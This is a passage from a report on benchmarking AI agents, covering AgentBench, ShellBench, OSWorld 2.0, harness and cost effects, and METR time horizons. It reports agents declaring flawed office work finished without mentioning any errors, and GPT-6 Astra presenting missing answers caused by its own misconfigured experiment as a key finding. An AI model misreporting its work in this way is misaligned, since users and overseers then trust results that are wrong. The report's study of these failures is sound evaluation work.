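The separate scores showed the effects of training on code more clearly than the totals did. CodeLlama-13b, which was trained on code, scored 43.8 in shopping, compared with 25.3 for Llama-2-13b, but scored 0 in the card game, compared with 26.4. Liu and colleagues recommended code training as a way to improve agents in their 2023 preprint, but called its effects ambivalent in the 2024 conference version.

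That version also added two newer models, Claude 3 Opus and GLM-4, and kept the old weights, so the earlier totals did not change. Opus scored 3.11 and GLM-4 scored 2.89, both below GPT-4. Opus had the best database score so far, 51.7, but scored only 27.9 in shopping, where every earlier commercial model had scored at least 49.7.

Liu and colleagues have since extended the project twice. VisualAgentBench (2024) uses five new environments, including Minecraft and mobile phone apps, to test models that can process images. AgentBench FC (2025) keeps five of the original environments and drops the card game, the puzzles and browsing. "FC" stands for function calling, in which a model requests a tool in a standard structured form instead of writing its action as free text.

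The new version also abandons the weighting. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRL*, ran each task set four times and took a plain mean of the five success rates:

| Model | Household | Database | Knowledge graph | Operating system | Shopping | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B after AgentRL training | 94.5 | 70.4 | 77.0 | 51.7 | 58.6 | 70.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 Thinking | 69.0 | 68.4 | 64.4 | 51.0 | 38.3 | 58.2 |
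| GPT-5 | 65.4 | 63.2 | 64.1 | 34.5 | 33.7 | 52.2 |
| GPT-4o | 28.3 | 54.3 | 49.3 | 38.5 | 27.8 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B before training | 32.1 | 55.8 | 33.8 | 37.0 | 27.5 | 37.2 |

The leading model is fairly small and was trained on these five kinds of task. Training raised its mean score by 33 points, but its score on BFCL-v3, a separate test of tool calling, by only 1.5. Its lead over GPT-5 is therefore evidence that the training method works, but only weak evidence of which model is the better general agent.

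A rising mean can hide a drop in one environment. In the same paper, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only on database tasks improved on those tasks from 48.4 to 73.9, and its overall mean rose from 27.2 to 31.9, but its success rate on household tasks fell from 8.7 to 0.2.

The results also include a misleading comparison between GPT-5 and AgentLM-70B, an older model whose mean of 51.4 is almost level with GPT-5's. AgentLM-70B's shopping figure is a partial-credit reward copied from an earlier paper, while GPT-5's is a success rate, a stricter measure.

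These results are not directly comparable with those from 2023. GPT-4o scored 28.3 on the household tasks, 50 points below GPT-4's score in the original version. The original harness gave each model a worked example of the same type of household task and replaced any reply that did not match an allowed action with the most similar allowed action. The drop is more likely due to changes in such help and in how models issue actions than to a loss of ability. The shopping scores are lower partly because the new version counts only complete successes.

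In April 2026, Steel.dev's third-party *AgentBench* leaderboard still had the trained Qwen model first at 70.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 58.9%, the highest of any model not trained specifically on these tasks. No newer commercial model appeared in the top ten, so AgentBench offers little evidence about the strongest agents of late 2026. The test data have also been public since the conference version, so later models' training data may include them.

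Researchers still use the individual environments. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) uses six of them to study training. The online service behind the knowledge-graph tasks has become unstable, so *UniACE* (2026) replaces it with a separate file for each task that holds only the relevant part of the graph. Every agent then searches the same data, but searching a small extract may be easier than searching all of Freebase.

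## What current benchmarks test, and how harness and budget change the result

Claude Opus 5.5 scores 98% on a set of browser-based office tasks and 47% on a set of everyday errands. The two tests, which both appeared in late 2026, differ in their tasks and in how strictly they are graded. Each score also depends on the harness and on how much computation the evaluator paid for.

### Six recent tests

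*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks based on patterns in more than 10 million requests to personal AI assistants. Each task puts the agent in a workspace of emails, receipts, calendars and chat logs, typically 188 files, some of them out of date. A language model grades 90 of the tasks, and code checks the other ten. A task graded by the model usually has seven or eight criteria, and the agent has to meet all of them to pass. More than half of the criteria concern safety, such as keeping a bank token out of a message to the finance department. The November release covered 12 models and 53,100 runs. A December revision raised this to 19 models and 84,600 runs.

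XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 tasks on a desktop computer. The median task takes a skilled person 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim. It has to find the right amount among many receipts, recover employee details from an earlier report, react to an email that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency. The researchers built their own versions of 31 websites, including a bank and an email service, so that they could control and inspect them. Each task has about 27 checkpoints. Code checks most of them, and a language model decides about 12% of the total score.

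*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) collects projects that professionals had already completed, across 55 fields of computer-based work. Many of its graders include a check that the work must pass to earn any credit. For example, a cutting path for a machine tool scores 0 if the tool would collide with something, and otherwise earns credit for accuracy. The published results cover about 150 of the 1,490 tasks, in three tiers of difficulty.

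Terminal-Bench tests agents in a text terminal, and code checks the state of the machine afterwards. MindStudio, a company that sells software for building agents, reports version 4.0 scores of 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra, 55.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The office tasks come from Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026). The agent edits files in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. Code then checks the saved files item by item.

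Epoch AI, a research group, tests AI agents on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. People grade the output against the standard Epoch applies to its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the latest results.

| Test | Source of tasks | Where the agent works | What the score counts | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
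| ShellBench | Requests to personal assistants | Cluttered folders and simulated apps | Runs that meet every criterion | 62.5% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Tutorials, forums and the builders' own work | Desktop and 31 websites | Tasks fully completed | 20.6% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professionals' finished projects | Linux or Windows machine | Tasks with full credit | 24.0% (GPT-5.5) |
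| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Written for the test | Text terminal | Tasks passed | 57.9% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Office tasks | Written for the test | Office programs in a browser | Average partial credit | 98% (three models) |
| Epoch AI's work tasks | Epoch's own work | Varies by task | Share of the rubric met | About 82% (Claude Fable 5.2) |

The OSWorld 2.0 and Agents' Last Exam figures come from models released before GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has since reported OSWorld 2.0 scores of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are probably partial-credit scores, comparable to June's best partial-credit result of 54.8% rather than to the full-completion rate of 20.6%.

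### Why the scores are so far apart

Much of the difference comes from strict grading. One ShellBench task asks the agent to pick a restaurant for a friend that evening and to name the exact files that settled the budget and timing. The agent chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts, but only 220 attempts passed. Another 518 met every criterion except naming the right files. Without that requirement, the pass rate would have been 87% instead of 26%. The criterion is fair because the request asked for the files, but many people would have been happy with just the restaurant. Of the 90 judged tasks, 77 have a criterion of this kind.

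The office study's 98% is an expected score, so the share of tasks completed without any error may be much lower. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 earns 54.8% in partial credit but fully completes only 20.6% of tasks, a gap of 34 points.

Safety checks account for less of the difference. In ShellBench, 48.3% of all runs met every correctness criterion, and 42.9% passed once the safety criteria counted too. Some safety failures are omissions. In 76% of attempts at one task, for example, the agent's plan did not properly cover a child's school pickup.

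The safety figures also depend on a judge that makes mistakes. The judge is GPT-6.1 Sol, which was also one of the models tested and came third. Koc and colleagues had people regrade a sample of individual criteria. Where the human verdict was clear, it matched the judge's 89.9% of the time (κ = 0.75), but the human graders upheld only 10 of the 17 safety failures it had reported. Under all-or-nothing grading, one wrong "fail" fails the whole run, and nobody regraded whole tasks, so we don't know how often this happens.

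Hidden requirements make a task harder even when the work is simple. In the restaurant task, a saved web page lists one place as open, but an email says it has closed for a private event. An agent that stops at the web page gets the answer wrong. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on ShellBench's November release, attributes 51% of failures to agents that found the right information but left part of the job undone. OSWorld 2.0 reports a similar weakness. Its agents could click and write code well enough, but they lost track of constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task and guessed when they should have asked the user.

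Longer tasks leave more room for all of these errors. A typical task in the original OSWorld takes a person about two minutes, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on a revised version of that test. On OSWorld 2.0, where the typical task takes 48 times as long, the same model completes 20.6%. Sun and colleagues compare two benchmarks using the same model and harness. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness scores 82% on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench but 23.3% on the part of Agents' Last Exam that agents can attempt from a terminal. Both sets have about 100 tasks, but those in Agents' Last Exam are professional projects that take longer and often require specialist knowledge.

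Benchmark builders also look for tasks that current models fail. ShellBench tasks had to pass an automated review that covered difficulty, based on trial runs by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, so tasks that those two models completed easily may be missing. The hardest tier of Agents' Last Exam consists of tasks on which most agents score zero. A low score on such a test shows that hard tasks remain, but it is poor evidence of how much ordinary work agents can do.

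### Saturation and what remains after it

A benchmark is saturated when the best agents score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Artificial Analysis found that its benchmark of office work was saturated before release. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. They lost most of their points on two tasks that involve following a drawn line. All four scored between 99.5% and 100% on the other 50 tasks, so their order depended on those two. The researchers tried several ways to make the tasks harder, but none produced fair tasks that separated the top models on browser use.

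The strongest agents now make almost no mistakes in clicking, typing or saving. Most of their remaining errors come from misreading a value on the screen. In the seven models that Artificial Analysis audited, reading errors caused 48% to 100% of the lost points, depending on the model.

The agents rarely report these errors. In 349 of 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported the work as done and mentioned no limitation. An agent gets no signal that it has misread a number, so a user who needs every figure to be right still has to check the whole file. Running the task again often doesn't help. For four of the models, 29% to 54% of the losses were on items the model got wrong in every attempt.

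The study's title calls browser-based office work "solved", which is true of these 52 tasks. Each comes with a short, clear brief and the files already available. ShellBench tests some of the same models on requests that require the agent to find out more for itself. Claude Opus 5.5 passes only 53% there, even at its highest effort setting.

Models that look equal on benchmarks can also differ on real work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's own tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. The tasks come from one research organisation, so the gap may differ in other kinds of work.

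*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) notes that Epoch would have rejected or revised all of these results if an employee had submitted them, so a score of 65% does not mean that the agent can take over 65% of the job. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models, which someone who read only the write-up could easily have believed.

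Epoch has also removed from the set a basic chart task that Claude Fable 5.1 usually gets right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing solved tasks keeps a benchmark useful for comparing new models, but the average score can then stay level while agents take over more of the job.

### The same model in different harnesses

Koc and colleagues ran almost every model in five harnesses. Anthropic makes Claude Code and OpenAI makes Codex, while Pi, Hermes and OpenClaw come from other developers. These are the pass rates of five of the models:

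| Model | Pi | Hermes | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% | 64.7% | 62.4% | 55.4% | 64.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.0% | 65.3% | 60.0% | 63.0% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.6% | 61.1% | 60.0% | 54.1% | 63.7% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 56.0% | 44.6% | 48.7% | 38.1% | 49.4% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 34.1% | 27.3% | 33.3% | 35.4% | 19.6% |
| Average of 18 models | 44.7% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 42.4% | 42.2% |

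The averages in the last row are close together, so no harness is much better than the others in general. But the choice of harness can matter a lot for a particular model. GPT-6 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.7 points in Codex and loses to it by 7.6 points in Claude Code, so a leaderboard that used only one of these harnesses would be misleading about which model is better.

Across all 18 models, the choice of model matters much more than the choice of harness. The gap between the best and worst model within one harness is typically 47.9 points, while the gap between the best and worst harness for one model is typically 8.3 points. Among the five highest-scoring models, the typical gap is 7.9 points between models and 9.6 points between harnesses. The gap between models shrinks partly because these five were selected for their high scores. Still, for someone choosing among the leading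 models, the harness matters about as much as the model.

Some of the low scores come from combinations of model and harness that don't work properly. In Claude Code, Muse Wonder Full failed every criterion in 18.9% of its runs, which Koc and colleagues treat as a sign that those runs produced no finished work to grade. Leaving them out would raise its pass rate from 38.1% to about 47%, close to its average across all harnesses. The published data do not show whether the model, the harness or the computing infrastructure caused these failures.

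The harness has effects of similar size on other benchmarks. On Agents' Last Exam, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 20.4% of tasks in the Cursor harness but only 13.2% in Claude Code, its developer's own harness. On OSWorld 2.0, the same model's completion rate rose from 13.9% to 18.2% when the harness let it take several actions at each step.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total. On two of the benchmarks, it compares a general-purpose harness with one made for the task. The specialised harness was more accurate in 20 of 24 comparisons but usually cost more. On a set of web tasks, Claude models did better with one harness and OpenAI models with another.

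The researchers also used a language model to search the logs for problems that the scores did not reveal. They found that an official τ-bench harness gave the agent worked examples taken from the test itself, so they discarded all results from that harness. On three other benchmarks, agents had run into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of the failed tasks. One benchmark instructed agents to leave the answer blank if they could not find the information, but the harness instructed them always to return an answer. Some agents therefore explained why they were not answering, and the grader marked the explanation wrong.

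Companies' own comparisons sometimes mix harnesses too. According to MindStudio, OpenAI's launch chart for GPT-6 Astra shows a score of 99.9% on a test of interactive reasoning. Astra ran with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next, but the older models on the chart had taken the test under less favourable conditions. Using that software is reasonable if the finished product also preserves reasoning, but the chart doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the model. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends reading every score together with the harness, tools and budget behind it.

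### More reasoning and larger budgets

Many models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before acting. Kapoor and colleagues compared a higher and a lower setting in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and the higher setting did no better in 21 of them. Those 21 include ties, although in their abstract they describe the result as lower accuracy in the majority of runs.

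The newer results from ShellBench are more favourable, with 18 of its 19 models scoring higher at the highest reasoning setting than at the lowest. Newer models may make better use of extra reasoning, and the settings have also changed. In the 2025 study, the "high" setting for Anthropic's models allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one). ShellBench also has 1,500 runs per setting for most models, which makes small gains easier to detect.

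The effort setting can decide which model comes first:

| Model | Lowest effort | Middle | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60.6% | 61.5% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60.4% | 59.4% | 56.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.1% | 63.2% | 64.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 50.5% | 59.5% | 66.4% |

ShellBench's overall ranking averages the three effort settings, which puts GPT-6.2 Astra fourth. It ranks first at the highest setting and is about ten points behind the leaders at the lowest. Gemini 4 Carbon is the only model that got worse with more effort. Most of its decline was in one harness, Pi, where its pass rate fell from 61.3% to 46.0%. Its pass rate in Codex rose by three points, so the decline may have more to do with how the model and Pi work together than with the value of reasoning.

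A larger step limit helps only if the agent can use the extra steps. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 completed about the same share of tasks with limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps. Claude Opus 4.8 used six times as many output tokens as GPT-5.5 and completed 20.6% of tasks, compared with 13.0% for GPT-5.5, while its partial-credit score was only five points higher. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that extra computation raises partial credit rather than completion, but the gap between these two models was larger in completion than in partial credit. Because the figures compare different models, they also cannot show how more computation would affect either one.

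### Comparing agents on cost and success

Expensive agents are often only slightly better than cheap ones. On Agents' Last Exam, Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code passed 22.0% of tasks for about $2,400, while Cursor's Composer 2.5 passed 20.4% for about $87. Kapoor and colleagues report that two agents on the same web benchmark cost $171 and $1,577 but differed by two points in accuracy. The most expensive model was among the best choices for its price on only one of their nine benchmarks.

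How an agent interacts with the computer also affects the cost. When Artificial Analysis replaced the browser with tools for running code, the top models scored 2 to 3 points higher on the office tasks, and an attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $0.94 instead of $2.90.

Dividing the cost by the success rate gives the cost per completed task, but this can be a poor guide because it leaves out the work of finding the failed tasks and doing them another way. On OSWorld 2.0, MiniMax M3 costs about $52 per completed task and Claude Opus 4.8 about $351, but MiniMax M3 leaves 95% of the tasks unfinished.

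A better method is to ask what an extra success is worth. Earlier, the average value of delegating a task was pV − (1 − p)L − c, where p is the success rate, V the value of a success, L the damage from a failure and c the cost of an attempt. If agent A is more accurate and more expensive than agent B, then A is the better choice when

(p_A − p_B) × (V + L) > c_A − c_B

On ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra passes 62.5% of runs at an estimated $1.10 per run, and GPT-6.1 Sol passes 61.4% at $0.19. Over 1,000 tasks, Astra would complete 11 more than Sol and cost $910 more, or about $83 for each extra success. Astra is worth choosing only if the difference in value between a success and a failure, V + L, is more than $83. That might be true of a tax return but probably not of a restaurant booking.

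Those figures are averages over five harnesses, and a user runs only one of them. The answer changes with the harness:

| Harness | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Astra's extra cost per extra success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi | 65.3% at $0.60 | 62.6% at $0.10 | $19 |
| Claude Code | 55.4% at $1.27 | 53.2% at $0.21 | $48 |
| Codex | 64.7% at $0.83 | 63.6% at $0.15 | $62 |
| Hermes | 64.7% at $0.86 | 64.7% at $0.15 | No extra successes |
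| OpenClaw | 62.4% at $1.94 | 63.0% at $0.33 | Fewer successes |

Astra costs more than three times as much in OpenClaw as in Pi and succeeds slightly less often, so switching from OpenClaw to Pi would save more than a dollar per task. The difference in price between Astra and Sol is large in every harness, although the costs are estimates from list prices. The differences in success rate are small enough that another 100 tasks could reverse them. On this evidence, Sol is the safer choice unless failures are expensive.

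Sol's lower price also leaves money for more attempts. Sol passed all three attempts in 45.8% of its groups of three. For its average to reach 61.4%, at least another 23% of the groups must have included one or two successes. So at least one of the three attempts succeeds in 69% of groups or more. That is higher than Astra's success rate on a single attempt, and the three Sol attempts together cost about $0.57, roughly half as much as one Astra attempt. This works only if the user can tell which attempt succeeded, and checking three restaurant notes against 180 files may cost more than the 53 cents saved.

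## How success falls as tasks get longer

Agents succeed more often on short tasks than on long ones, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how long the tasks are. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring agents by the length of task they can complete. An agent's 50% time horizon is the time skilled humans take on tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. METR, which developed the measure, publishes time horizons for leading models.

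### How METR estimates a horizon

METR starts by hiring professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and timing them on the tasks. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. About four people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people take 1, 2 and 4 hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or 2 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no valid timing for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead.

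The agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = β × log₂(h / t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's human time and h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how steeply p falls each time t doubles. The fit finds the h and β that best match the agent's passes and failures. METR gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that no one family dominates the fit.

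Suppose h is 2 hours and β is 0.7. Each doubling of task length then roughly halves the odds of success. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and ln(4) / 0.7 is 1.98, so we halve 2 hours about twice to get an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes.

| Human time | Success on METR's curve | Success with a constant risk per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% | 92% |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 84% |
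| 1 hour | 67% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 6% |

The last column is based on the assumption that the agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of human working time. This is the earlier pⁿ formula with each minute counted as a step. The two curves are close up to 2 hours but differ by a factor of three at 8 hours. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both kinds of curve to results on mathematical programming problems. The two fits gave almost the same ranking of models and similar horizons. The paper treats the logistic curve as a convenient form, not a description of how reasoning breaks down on harder problems.

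The slope matters most for the 80% horizon. It averaged about 0.6 on METR's original tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if more than half of the models have a slope below 0.25, because human time then predicts success too poorly. With a slope of 0.25, the agent in the example would still have a 50% horizon of 2 hours, but its 80% horizon would be under 3 minutes.

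Some users need much higher reliability than 80%. The example agent's 99% horizon would be about 76 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task an agent can manage, not how long it can run. Agents usually finish the tasks they pass several times faster than people do. METR would treat 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as one long task, because many people could work on them in parallel.

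An agent with a two-hour horizon also can't do every job that takes a person two hours. METR times people who are new to each task, as a freelancer or new hire would be, and someone who already knew the project would finish sooner. The tasks have clear goals that code can check, but in METR's small holistic scoring study, none of the four submissions that passed such checks was ready to merge. METR also applied the method to other fields in 2025 and found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision.

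The agent always passes some two-hour tasks and always fails others, so a 50% success rate across them doesn't mean it has a 50% chance on each. In METR's data, an agent's runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that this figure would be about 60% if runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a human.

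The human times are uncertain too. METR thinks they are probably too long, because professionals usually know the project they are working on. But METR leaves out failed attempts, which can make hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for these failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

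The growth rate is much less sensitive to such errors. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon doubles, and the ratio between two models' horizons stays the same. In ErnestScribbler's tests, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that grows with task length could be an exception. For example, if METR assigned its best people to the hardest tasks, those tasks would look too short, and the doubling time would be wrong too. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

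### Why estimates above 16 hours became unreliable

METR expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228 in *Time Horizon 1.1*, in January 2026. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest.

The new tasks changed some horizons a lot. GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as GPT-4's on the old tasks and 59 times as long on the new ones. The estimate of how long horizons have taken to double since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to chance, and only a small part to the new software it used to run the agents.

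Within weeks, the expanded set was too easy for the best model. To find the task length at which success falls to 50%, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that, and the hardest tasks took people only about 30 hours. *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a post by a METR employee, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Because the agent fails so few long tasks, the data set only a weak upper limit on its time horizon.

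METR put Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker says in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, and four attempts would cost $32,000. Few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for a month to take part.

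### Is every tenfold rise alike?

METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 3 to 30 minutes looks the same as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The two rises would represent equal gains in ability if each doubling of the time a task takes humans made it harder for AI by the same amount. METR assumes this when it fits its logistic curve.

Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians, tested the assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to the time a person needs for the task. Difficulty rose steadily over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 20 minutes is therefore, on average, not much harder for an AI than one that takes 3 minutes.

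In a flat stretch, a small improvement can produce a large jump in the horizon. Suppose all tasks between 2 and 30 minutes were equally hard. A model that passed 49% of them would have a horizon of about 2 minutes, and one that passed 51% would have a horizon of at least 30 minutes. That two-point gain would multiply the horizon by 15. Beyond 30 minutes, the same multiple would require a much larger improvement.

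The flexible curve also predicts results better. When Nguyen and Fithian tested two versions of it on task families they had left out of the fitting, both beat a straight-line fit on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from models whose horizons METR had estimated at 2 to 15 minutes, largely models from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, all the curves nearly coincide, so the flat stretch hardly affects estimates for recent agents.

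METR's chart may still record ability well. On a suitable scale, Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of each model's ability matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). The straight-line fit converts equal gains in ability into equal multiples of time, whether or not the tasks follow that pattern. A tenfold rise on METR's chart may therefore represent a similar gain in ability each time, but some of the figures in the flat stretch are then wrong if read as task lengths.

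Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, but warn that difficulty may not keep rising steadily on tasks longer than those in METR's set. If difficulty levels off again at, say, 50 hours, horizons will rise sharply without a matching gain in ability.

### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR on 20 November 2026, gives results from a harder set of tasks. The new set includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or rising roughly tenfold each year.

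That rate does not clearly differ from earlier ones. *Time Horizon 1.1* gave a doubling time of 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for models since 2024, so the estimate depends on the starting year as well as on the tasks.

Results were weaker on work that needs judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems and had its researchers score the designs. METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

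Models have made some progress on designing tests. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", and models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar". No design was useful to the staff, so a design can presumably meet the bar without being useful to them. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

One reason for the gap may be how companies train their models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when a computer can check the result quickly, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to a task such as choosing a research direction, where it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. METR measures its horizon on the kind of task that suits this training, so the horizon may overstate what an agent can do on other kinds of task.

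### Success on work that researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a view of agents at work inside the company. OpenAI estimated how often agents finish the tasks its researchers give them without a person stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports these results:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
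| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The figures allow a rough comparison with METR's. With 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middles of the two bands, fitting METR's curve to the October figures gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. The March figures give about 50 minutes, so the horizon doubled roughly every five months. Both estimates could be well off, because each rests on only two points and the March one lies outside the bands. Even so, 2.2 hours is far below the work week reported for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks.

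Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at 80% success and finds a 33-fold gap when the models are matched. He concludes that METR's trend greatly overstates what agents can do in real research. But he converted the models' scores on an index of many benchmarks into METR horizons instead of using horizons METR had measured for them, and this conversion adds another source of error.

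Naam also discusses the objection that some delegated tasks may be impossible. Benchmark builders try to remove tasks that nobody can complete, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix an experiment that cannot work. Impossible tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If 15% of the tasks given to the earlier agent with a two-hour horizon are impossible, it has to pass 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall. This reduces its 80% horizon from 30 minutes to about 8.

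The type of task also seems to matter more than a doubling in length. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the software that runs finished models, a gap of 54 points. The gap between the two length bands in October was 11 points.

With differences this large, the overall success rate can rise just because people delegate different work. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of the software tasks all year. If monitoring makes up 10% of delegated tasks in March and 40% in October, and the software tasks make up the rest, the overall rate rises from 30% to 47% with no improvement in the agents. OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October, so better choices about what to delegate may explain part of the rise.

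The success rate can also understate the agents' improvement, because researchers who come to trust agents may give them harder tasks of the same length. OpenAI could correct for changes in the mix by calculating a rate for each type of task and weighting each type by its share of tasks in March. In the example, this gives 30% in both months. The weighting would not correct for researchers choosing easier or harder tasks within a type. To measure the agents' improvement directly, OpenAI could run the March and October agents on the same random sample of delegated tasks.

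## Tracing a failed run to its cause

A developer cannot learn why a run failed from a success rate or a progress rate. The easiest way to look for the cause is to record how each run ended. Reading the whole trajectory takes more work, and changing one step and rerunning the rest takes even more.

### How runs end

Liu and colleagues labelled every AgentBench run by how it ended. The table gives the share of runs with each label in the eight environments. "Out of turns" also covers runs in which the agent kept repeating itself.

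| Environment | Complete | Input too long | Invalid format | Invalid action | Out of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 75.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 23.9% |
| Database | 37.9% | 0.7% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 8.0% |
| Knowledge graph | 30.1% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 67.9% |
| Card game | 51.2% | 0.0% | 38.5% | 10.2% | 0.0% |
| Puzzles | 14.0% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.5% |
| Household | 13.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 64.1% | 22.1% |
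| Shopping | 54.9% | 0.0% | 17.2% | 0.0% | 27.8% |
| Browsing | 56.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% | 35.0% |

Liu and colleagues blame invalid formats and actions mostly on poor instruction following, and running out of turns on weak reasoning and decision-making. The labels alone do not support this, because they record only how a run failed. A household agent may try an impossible action because it has lost track of which actions are available, or because it is wrong about which cabinet it is standing in front of. Both runs get the same label, although the first is a failure to follow instructions and the second a failure of comprehension.

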